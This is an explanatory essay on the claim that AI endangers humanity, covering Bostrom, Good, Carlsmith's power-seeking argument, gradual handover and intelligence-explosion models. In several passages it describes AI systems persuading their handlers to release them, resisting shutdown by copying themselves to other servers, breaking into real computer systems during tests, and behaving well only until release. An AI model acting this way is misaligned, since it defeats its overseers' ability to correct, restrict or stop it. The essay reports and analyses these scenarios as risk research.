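# Is AI a direct danger to humanity? The claims about automated science, moral and legal authority, and social dominance

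## What the claim says and where it comes from

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is a direct danger to humanity is roughly that AI systems could come to do most scientific research, settle moral and legal questions on people's behalf, and hold more power over society than people do, and that this could lead to human extinction or permanent subjection. Warnings about clever machines are older than computers, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) brought the main parts of this claim together in six pages. Journalists still quote the paper, as the *Los Angeles Times* did in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), at the height of a public row over AI.

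Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific creativity to general wisdom and social skill. This excludes Deep Blue, which was only good at chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

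Bostrom then makes three predictions, each with a little less confidence than the last. A superintelligence "would" do research with superhuman efficiency, which follows almost from the definition. It "could" surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. And it "may" become unstoppably powerful. The third prediction depends partly on the first, because he expects much of the power to come from technologies the system would invent, including weapons capable of safely disarming a nuclear state. The rest would come from planning and persuasion. Even a system on an isolated computer that could communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it.

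Whether such a system causes a catastrophe depends on its goal. Bostrom saw no reason why an artificial intellect should share human motives, and he imagined one that wanted only to make paperclips and turned first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also described a less obvious failure, a "false utopia" that looks desirable in advance but turns out to have destroyed something essential to human flourishing.

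Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, and that once it exists it could help against other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He thought the overall risk would be smallest if people built it with great care, as soon as possible. He also wrote of delegating "many investigations and decisions", including those about policy. The legal part of the present claim extends that idea, since the paper doesn't mention courts or judges.

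### Forerunners

Few parts of the claim were new in 2003. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that people were breeding their own successors. Machines were gaining the power to regulate themselves, and over the ages humanity would become "the inferior race", weaker than the machines and also morally below them, because machines would feel no greed or jealousy. The letter is partly a joke, and it looks forward to the courtship of steam engines. Butler did not expect the machines to massacre people. They would need people to feed and mend them, so they would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and said that if this was thought impossible, people were already becoming servants of the machines.

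Alan Turing took up the idea in a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). Most of the talk is about how a machine might learn from experience under a schoolmaster, and only the last paragraph discusses what would follow. Turing thought that once the method had started, machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing considered the obvious remedy of turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing said that even if this worked, humans as a species would feel greatly humbled.

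I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, supplied the mechanism. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out that condition, but Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the statement that human survival depends on building one early.

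Good reached each of Bostrom's three points, though years apart. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), collects the passages in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, leading to either utopia or the extermination of humanity. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained why an off switch might fail. In 1982 he suggested building an ultraintelligent machine and then asking it to solve the problems of philosophy, since philosophers had not managed it in 2,500 years. Bostrom's main contribution was to join these points into one argument that depends on the machine's goals.

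### The basic terms

"Direct danger" is a descriptive label for harm to humanity that comes from what AI systems themselves do or decide, though it is not a settled technical term. Misuse, by contrast, is harm that a person or a state intends and that AI helps to carry out. The two may become serious at different times. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent voice on AI safety, told the news agency AFP that existential fears do not concern current systems, and that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk over the next year or two. The interview appeared in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026).

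An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's false utopia, in which everyone is alive, is an example of the second. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to steer their own society, whether something takes that power from them or they give it away. Butler's well-fed human livestock have lost it. Whether disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much people lose and whether they can get it back.

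A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment doesn't require malice or scale. For example, a customer-service program that learns to close complaints without solving them is misaligned, but it doesn't threaten anyone's existence. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, a definition paraphrased from Bostrom. Such a system could be aligned, and most misaligned systems so far have been far less capable.

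### Capability, authority and power

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from failing to distinguish between what an AI system can do (capability), what people let it decide (authority), and what it can enforce, including against people who object (power).

Scientific research is a capability. A correct proof is correct whoever found it, and nobody has to grant permission for that. (Laboratories, money and test subjects are another matter, and there permission counts for a good deal.)

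Deciding legal cases is a form of authority. A program that correctly predicted every ruling of a supreme court for ten years would still not have decided a case, because a ruling binds only when a constitution or a statute gives it effect. Reasoning well about ethics is a capability, but settling a moral question for other people requires that they accept the answer. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than people, so people could delegate decisions to it. That conclusion needs the further premise that better judgement is reason enough to hand over a decision, which many people would reject even if they agreed that the superintelligence was more accurate.

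Dominance is a form of power, and the test for it is whether a system keeps deciding outcomes after people withdraw the authority they gave it. A system that does so has power of its own, because its authority has ended.

These properties get mixed up because one can turn into another. In Good's argument about the off switch, authority becomes power in small steps. The machine recommends who should operate it and that they be well paid, and it favours older operators who don't fear losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots, and by then the switch is out of reach. The writer Cade, whom Muehlhauser's timeline also quotes, described a national version in 1966. A government that limits the information its machine receives will get worse decisions from it, while one that sets no limits has more or less surrendered the country to the machine's judgement. Governments that set no limits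 will outcompete the cautious ones, which pushes everyone towards surrender. In Bostrom's example, an isolated computer persuades its handlers to release it, so capability becomes power without any grant of authority. These are all stories about what could happen, and each conversion needs its own evidence. A high score on a mathematics test is little evidence that a system could hold out against an army or that a parliament would ever appoint it as a judge.

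Four invented cases show how the terms work.

The first case is a man with a grudge who makes a weapon with a chatbot's help. The chatbot supplies some of the capability, but nobody has given it any authority, and the man holds any power the weapon confers. This is misuse, even if the weapon kills everyone on earth. The chatbot may help him because it is perfectly aligned with its user.

A hypothetical country appoints an AI judge and abolishes appeals. The judge is fairer than the humans it replaced, nobody is misusing it, and it is not misaligned. Its power depends on the police and bailiffs who carry out its rulings, and on parliament, which could restore appeals at any time. But its authority is complete, and the people before it cannot correct its mistakes. This is disempowerment in one area of public life, even though people gave up the power voluntarily and the verdicts are fair. If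 parliament later tried to restore appeals and could not, perhaps because nobody still knew the law well enough to hear them, the country would face loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system.

A government that runs a highly persuasive chatbot to keep its citizens docile is harder to classify. This is misuse, because the government intends the harm and holds the power. But the citizens may lose their ability to steer their society just as thoroughly as if a machine had seized it. Misuse can therefore end in disempowerment, which a sharp division between "bad people" and "bad machines" would miss. Bostrom had a similar worry about a superintelligence that serves only its creators or those who commissioned it. He listed it next to the paperclip factory as a failure to give the system philanthropic goals. Under the definitions above, building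 a system to subjugate other people is misuse, while the paperclip factory is misalignment.

The last case, an AI system that resists shutdown, is the clearest example of direct danger among the four. Its operators want it off, so it is misaligned on at least that point, and they have withdrawn whatever authority it had. Its power depends on whether the resistance works. If the system copies itself to another server and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later, it has shown a worrying aim but very little power. If nobody can delete the copy, people have lost control of the system, though more would still have to happen to cause a catastrophe.

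### Why it became front-page news in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its chief rival, OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He predicted systems that could hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. These predictions cover research and power but not moral and legal authority, which also played little part in the statements that followed.

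Those statements contributed as much to the story as the resignation did. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered similar posts from OpenAI staff and a former Google DeepMind researcher. Some went less far than others. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, said he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, though he found the pace of development terrifying.

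Coxon and Hubinger both feared superintelligence arising from systems that improve themselves, the mechanism Good described in 1965. Nobody in this group said that existing systems could wipe out humanity. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times, reports that Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now" and that the worst current models could do was perhaps hack into infrastructure and cause a lot of damage. Hubinger also called the risk from current models low.

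Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026). He worried about what the pressure to race would do later. So his account is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe and say to one another, but he did not claim to have found a hidden dangerous system.

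Sceptics answered that talk of doom is good for business, since it makes a product sound powerful and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, as saying that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". That doesn't explain Coxon's own motives well. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up that money shows that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, made a criticism that Coxon's loss of equity doesn't answer. He told the Associated Press that the scenarios are science fiction that happens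 to appeal to the sort of people the laboratories want to recruit. Other security specialists took the summer's incidents seriously but thought the record called for tighter oversight rather than panic, as Peter Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

It is unclear why Coxon's post spread so far, since better-known people had said much the same before. Lichtenberg (2026) compares the cases in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak about the risk. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing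 development. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

Part of the answer is surely that OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted over the summer that models under test had broken into real computer systems. Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public mood. Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 77% were worried about electricity prices. That grievance has nothing to do with superintelligence, but it left people ready to hear criticism of the industry. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't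 indicate whether Coxon was right.

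## How the argument for catastrophe is put together

The usual starting point for taking the argument apart is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He set a deadline of 2070, so that many of his readers would live to see whether he was right, and divided the argument into six premises. In shortened form, with a name added to each, they are:

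1. Feasibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. Misalignment: it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
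4. Power-seeking: some of the systems in use will seek power in ways nobody intended, and will do more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The feasibility premise requires only that AI systems be better than people at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion, so they could fall well short of Bostrom's superintelligence. Carlsmith also doesn't assume an intelligence explosion or a single machine that rules the world. Many systems could compete with one another and still leave people without power. He points out that no single human institution rules the world today, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run.

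The misalignment premise compares two engineering problems, and it concerns only the situations a system will actually meet. A program that would seize power if it were put in charge of an army, but never is, counts as safe enough for Carlsmith's purposes. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that behaves well in every possible situation, but much less clear that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in practice.

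The trillion dollars of damage in the power-seeking premise is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. The premise could therefore come true while most of the world carried on much as before, which is why disempowerment is a separate premise.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts her outline with the claim that any superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. Carlsmith includes planning in his definition of the systems that worry him, so a reader who doubts that AI systems will have goals should assign lower probabilities to his first two premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in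 training or in use. A system that can tell the difference could behave well until its release. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, summarizes it in one sentence, in which AI agents will have a motive to seek power almost whatever their goals are, "thereby disempowering humanity" (*What power seeking theorems do not show*). This summary does not separate trying to get power from getting it. Thorstad goes on to challenge the mathematical results behind the claim about motive.

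### The arithmetic

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Misalignment | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
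| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These are personal judgements, and Carlsmith asks readers to treat them as tentative. He gave a 20% chance that the incentives premise is false because collections of narrow, specialised tools might do most of the work instead. His 40% for misalignment partly reflects a hope that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot. For disempowerment, he considered that serious incidents can provoke a strong response. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped turn countries like the United States away from nuclear power. He weighed this against the fact that a world that has already let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage has ignored or mishandled many warnings.

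In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. In November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to systems that seek power, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the original 5%.

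The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising Carlsmith's figures for misalignment and disempowerment from 40% to 80% each increases the total from about 5% to about 21%. Someone who accepts his figures for the building and release of the systems but expects the damage to stay small might put power-seeking at 25% and disempowerment at 5%, which lowers the total to about 0.25%. The two totals differ by a factor of more than 80, although each comes from changing only two of the six numbers. Carlsmith's own totals ran from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end figures for the premises.

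It also matters which premises change. If the first two became certain tomorrow, the total would rise to just under 10% and could go no further without a change in the other four. A new model that beats the best scientists is evidence for feasibility, and after a certain point more evidence of the same kind adds very little. (There is one complication. If capabilities improve very fast, people have less time to notice failures and correct them, so fast progress is also a reason to raise the later premises.)

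The optimistic numbers in the example come from superforecasters, generalists with strong records on shorter-range questions, whom the forecasting company Good Judgment asked about Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that they were more confident than he was about feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and misalignment (58%). They were less confident about what would happen next, giving 25% for power-seeking, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. So they mostly agreed that people would build dangerous systems, but doubted that the danger would become uncontrollable.

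### What the multiplication requires

The calculation rests on a rule of probability that holds for any list of events. For three of them it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The events don't have to be independent, but each probability after the first must assume the earlier events happened. Say a river has a 10% chance of flooding a town on Monday and a 10% chance on Tuesday. If it floods on Monday, the water will probably still be there on Tuesday, so the chance of a Tuesday flood rises to something like 80%. The chance of floods on both days is then about 8%, not the 1% you get by multiplying 10% by 10%.

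This is hard to do well with AI. To judge the disempowerment premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which powerful systems exist, many people use them, the safety methods have failed, and the damage has already passed a trillion dollars, and then ask what would happen next. Someone who slips back into thinking about today's governments and companies will give too low a number at this step and every later one.

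Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, named this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's first run for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive. After Trump passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable at the start. He thinks Silver went wrong by judging the last two stages without imagining how strong a candidate who had survived the first four would look.

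A long chain of premises can also mislead because people avoid extreme numbers. Few forecasters like to say 99% about anything contested, so each extra premise lowers the combined probability whether or not it adds real doubt. For example, ten premises at 80% each give a combined probability of about 11%.

Carlsmith knew of these objections and tried a version with only three premises: feasibility at 65%, misalignment at 35%, and disempowerment on a catastrophic scale at 20%. This also gives about 5%, but it's a weak test because he was used to the longer version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. The superforecasters' answers provide a better test. Multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, but when asked directly for the chance that all six premises were true, they said 1%. Part of that gap may come from using medians, since the median answers to different questions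 can come from different people. Still, Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction.

Multiplying the probabilities is still reasonable despite these objections. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, a direct guess at the final probability still depends on all six, and the forecaster may have overlooked some of them. The sensible way to use the chain is to find where two people disagree. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers into it for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided his number for power-seeking was too low and moved to about 4%. His result is close to Carlsmith's, but Shah had commented on earlier stages of the work, and Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it.

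The other main objection is that a chain describes only one way for things to go wrong. Carlsmith agrees, and calls his total a lower bound. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A system that doesn't meet his definition might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like these, but he left out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong humans.

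Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, goes further and turns the structure around. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the two approaches: Carlsmith needs six conditions to hold together, while Soares lists several conditions, any one of which could cause a catastrophe. On that view, survival is the outcome that needs a long run of things to go right. The calculation changes too. For two routes, the rule is:

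P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If Carlsmith's route to catastrophe has a 5% chance and another route has a 3% chance, the total chance of catastrophe by either is between 5% and 8%, depending on how much the two routes overlap.

Soares's approach has its own version of the fallacy, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Someone who lists ten routes to disaster, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent will arrive at 65%. If all ten depend on the same thing, such as a failure of alignment, the true figure could be barely above 10%. Anyone can lower the total by splitting a route into more steps, or raise it by inventing more routes, so a number from either method means little without reasons for the chosen steps or routes. A more general doubt lowered Carlsmith's estimate. The whole story struck him as a very specific way for the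 future to go, and he suspected that most such stories turn out to be wrong.

### Seizure and handover

One route that Carlsmith's chain leaves out, the handover of power, is important enough to need its own premises. His argument is about seizure, in which AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have. They might hack computers, steal money, blackmail officials or threaten people with weapons, or they might sell useful services and wait. In a handover, people give power away step by step, because a system does each job better or more cheaply and anyone who refuses to use it falls behind. Cade's governments of 1966, which surrendered their countries to a machine's judgement to keep up with their rivals, are an early example. This kind of process is now called gradual disempowerment.

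Carlsmith describes the pressure behind a handover well, but his aim is to explain why people would use systems they had reason to fear. He imagines chimpanzees that are clever enough to design vaccines and cure cancer, and that will do so if people reward them properly. When a pandemic comes, people will want the vaccine. Politicians who refuse the chimpanzees' help will lose elections to politicians who accept it, and companies and armies will face the same choice. In Carlsmith's story the chimpanzees eventually see a chance to take over. But even if they never wanted anything except food and entertainment, after fifty years people might be unable to run a hospital or an election campaign without them.

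A handover therefore doesn't need a system that wants power. The two routes need different things from the six premises:

| Premise | Seizure | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Systems need ability, planning and an understanding of power | Ability may be enough |
| Incentives | People must want to use the systems | People must want to give them decisions as well as work |
| Misalignment | Needed | Not needed in Carlsmith's sense |
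| Power-seeking | Needed | Not needed |
| Disempowerment | Systems must overcome human resistance | People must become unable to take the decisions back |
| Catastrophe | Needed | Needed, and harder to show |

Dropping two premises doesn't necessarily make handover the more likely route, because the two remaining at the end of the chain need stronger support. If no system is resisting, it isn't obvious why people could not change their minds. A supporter of the handover argument has to explain what would permanently stop them. Perhaps nobody would remember how to do the work, or any country that took its decisions back would lose to countries that didn't. These obstacles are plausible, but people have overcome such things before.

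The catastrophe premise also changes in a handover, so it would be a mistake to use Carlsmith's 95% there. That figure applies to power that people lose unintentionally to systems they can't control. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems might ultimately be right if humanity chooses it deliberately and understands what it is doing. A handover fits neither case well, because people choose each step without choosing the result. Someone who mainly cares whether people live well may see no catastrophe in a society that machines run kindly and competently, while someone who thinks self-government is essential to humanity's prospects will see one. Forecasting skill doesn't settle that disagreement, which is also Carlsmith's reason for not deferring to the superforecasters' 40% on this premise.

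The two routes can also overlap. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking system could more easily control factories, laboratories and weapons if they were automated than if they needed human workers. If people have already handed control of them to AI, a system that later turns against people has much less left to seize. This is another reason not to add the probabilities of the two routes as if they were separate.

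### Where the three claims fit

The claims about research, authority and dominance support different parts of this structure. Research ability mostly supports feasibility, and Carlsmith lists scientific research first among his examples of tasks that bring power. It also strengthens the incentives to build AI, since people will want the cures it could produce. It can support the disempowerment premise too, because new technology is one way to gain power, though he points out that some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. Research ability alone is no reason to expect misalignment or power-seeking. Arguing directly from automated science to human extinction skips the four premises that lower Carlsmith's cumulative probability from 65% to about 5%.

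Moral and legal authority plays almost no part in the seizure route. Carlsmith mentions law chiefly as something an AI system might interfere with, by lobbying or by preventing enforcement. In the handover route, authority is what people give away. Evidence that people want AI systems to decide legal cases or settle moral questions would support that route's incentives premise, and evidence that people could no longer overrule the systems' decisions would support the claim of disempowerment.

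Moral ability, as distinct from authority, could count against the argument. If very intelligent systems came to see what was right and acted on it, losing power to them would be much less of a disaster. Carlsmith doubts that they would. A program designed to lose at chess, for example, would get better at losing as it grew more intelligent, but it wouldn't come to value winning or helping the poor.

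Social dominance is nearly the same as the disempowerment premise. Skill at persuasion, business or political strategy belongs under feasibility. But a system that already decides outcomes over people's objections has done most of what disempowerment requires, however it gained that power. It would still have to extend that power from one company or country to nearly all of humanity, and keep it permanently. Treating a persuasive chatbot as evidence of dominance counts the same fact twice, once as an ability and once as its result.

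## AI that does AI research, and whether progress could run away

Machines that can design better machines would not necessarily cause the intelligence explosion that Coxon and Hubinger fear and that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take longer to design, and then progress would slow down even with no humans involved. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a few quantities that economists have so far estimated only with very wide margins of error.

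### The feedback loop

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better at research and development (R&D), they add to the workforce that builds AI, and the larger workforce builds better systems. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some of the people warning about the loop work for companies that are trying to build it.

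They focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code used to train and run a model. A better chip takes years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately.

The automated workforce could be very large because a company can run many copies of one model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would need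 no more computing power to run than today's models, which may be wrong.

Older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better design software, which helps people design still better chips. But people still did much of the designing, and their speed limited how fast the loop could go. If AI systems did all the research, that limit would disappear.

A small version of the loop already works. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the company Weco AI in which one research agent rewrote the code of another. An agent here is a language model together with the code that lets it plan, run experiments and keep notes. Over eight days the first agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept the seven that beat the best version so far on a set of AI engineering tasks. The score rose from 0.703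 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The gains carried over to tasks not used in the selection, including weather forecasting.

However, the language models stayed the same throughout, and so did the agent that proposed the rewrites. When the team gave that job to one of the improved agents, they couldn't tell whether it did any better than the human-designed one. The successes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they didn't come faster as the run went on. This is evidence of repeated improvement but not yet of acceleration, though seven successes are too few to say much about a trend.

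### When the loop speeds up

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and L for the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a formula that economists developed to describe innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better.

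The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research labour doubles, if both grow steadily.

Once AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so labour (L) grows in proportion to software efficiency (A). The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1), which is less than 1 if r is above 1.

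The table shows the result if λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a figure Chan and colleagues take from recent estimates. Nine doublings make the software 512 times better.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 18 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.8 months | 2.2 years |
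| 1.9 | 0.72 | 10 days | 1.3 years |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied the history of three subfields of AI research, and 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of their three central estimates. In a note, Chan and colleagues give 90% credible intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the history of those fields is compatible with automated research that gradually fades.

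There are also reasons to distrust the central estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who wrote published papers, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Computing power grew very fast over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to more chips, which would make r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and a brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Either of these would make r too low. I think the evidence leans slightly towards r above 1.

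Chan and colleagues work through one case using the average of the three central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

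The λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1. Keeping the same r but setting λ to 1 delays the tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to about 23. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

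At best, the formula describes the early part of an explosion. In the 17-month example, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many fit into about 19 months. The software would become infinitely good two months after reaching ten times today's pace, which nobody expects. Chips can only run so fast, and researchers have to solve some problems before they can start on others. At some point r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Economists have also tested the formula mainly against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than anything in the table.

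Ord points out that growth reaches infinity in these models partly because of the formula economists happened to choose. If the speed of improvement were proportional to A × log(A) instead, growth would eventually outpace any exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. He also notes that A often measures efficiency, in which case the model describes a growing number of researchers whose ability stays the same. That is a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. He considers this a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making themselves smarter.

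### What could slow it down

The formula for r already accounts for diminishing returns through β. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, people have needed more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. The formula leaves out four other frictions, any of which could stop an explosion even if r is well above 1.

Computing power is probably the most serious constraint. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its models. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.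 More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can often extrapolate from very small models, and better methods might let them extrapolate further. But some ideas give large gains only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives fairly small gains without a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which every improvement is like this. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, capability would rise for a while and then stop, however good the automated researchers were.

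Data may limit which fields an intelligence explosion reaches more than whether it starts. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, which works because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research can be checked in a similar way, since an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments, so progress there might not keep up.

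A few tasks that are hard to automate could also hold up everything else. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can instantly do the work that takes up half of a project's time but can't do any of the rest, the project finishes only twice as fast.

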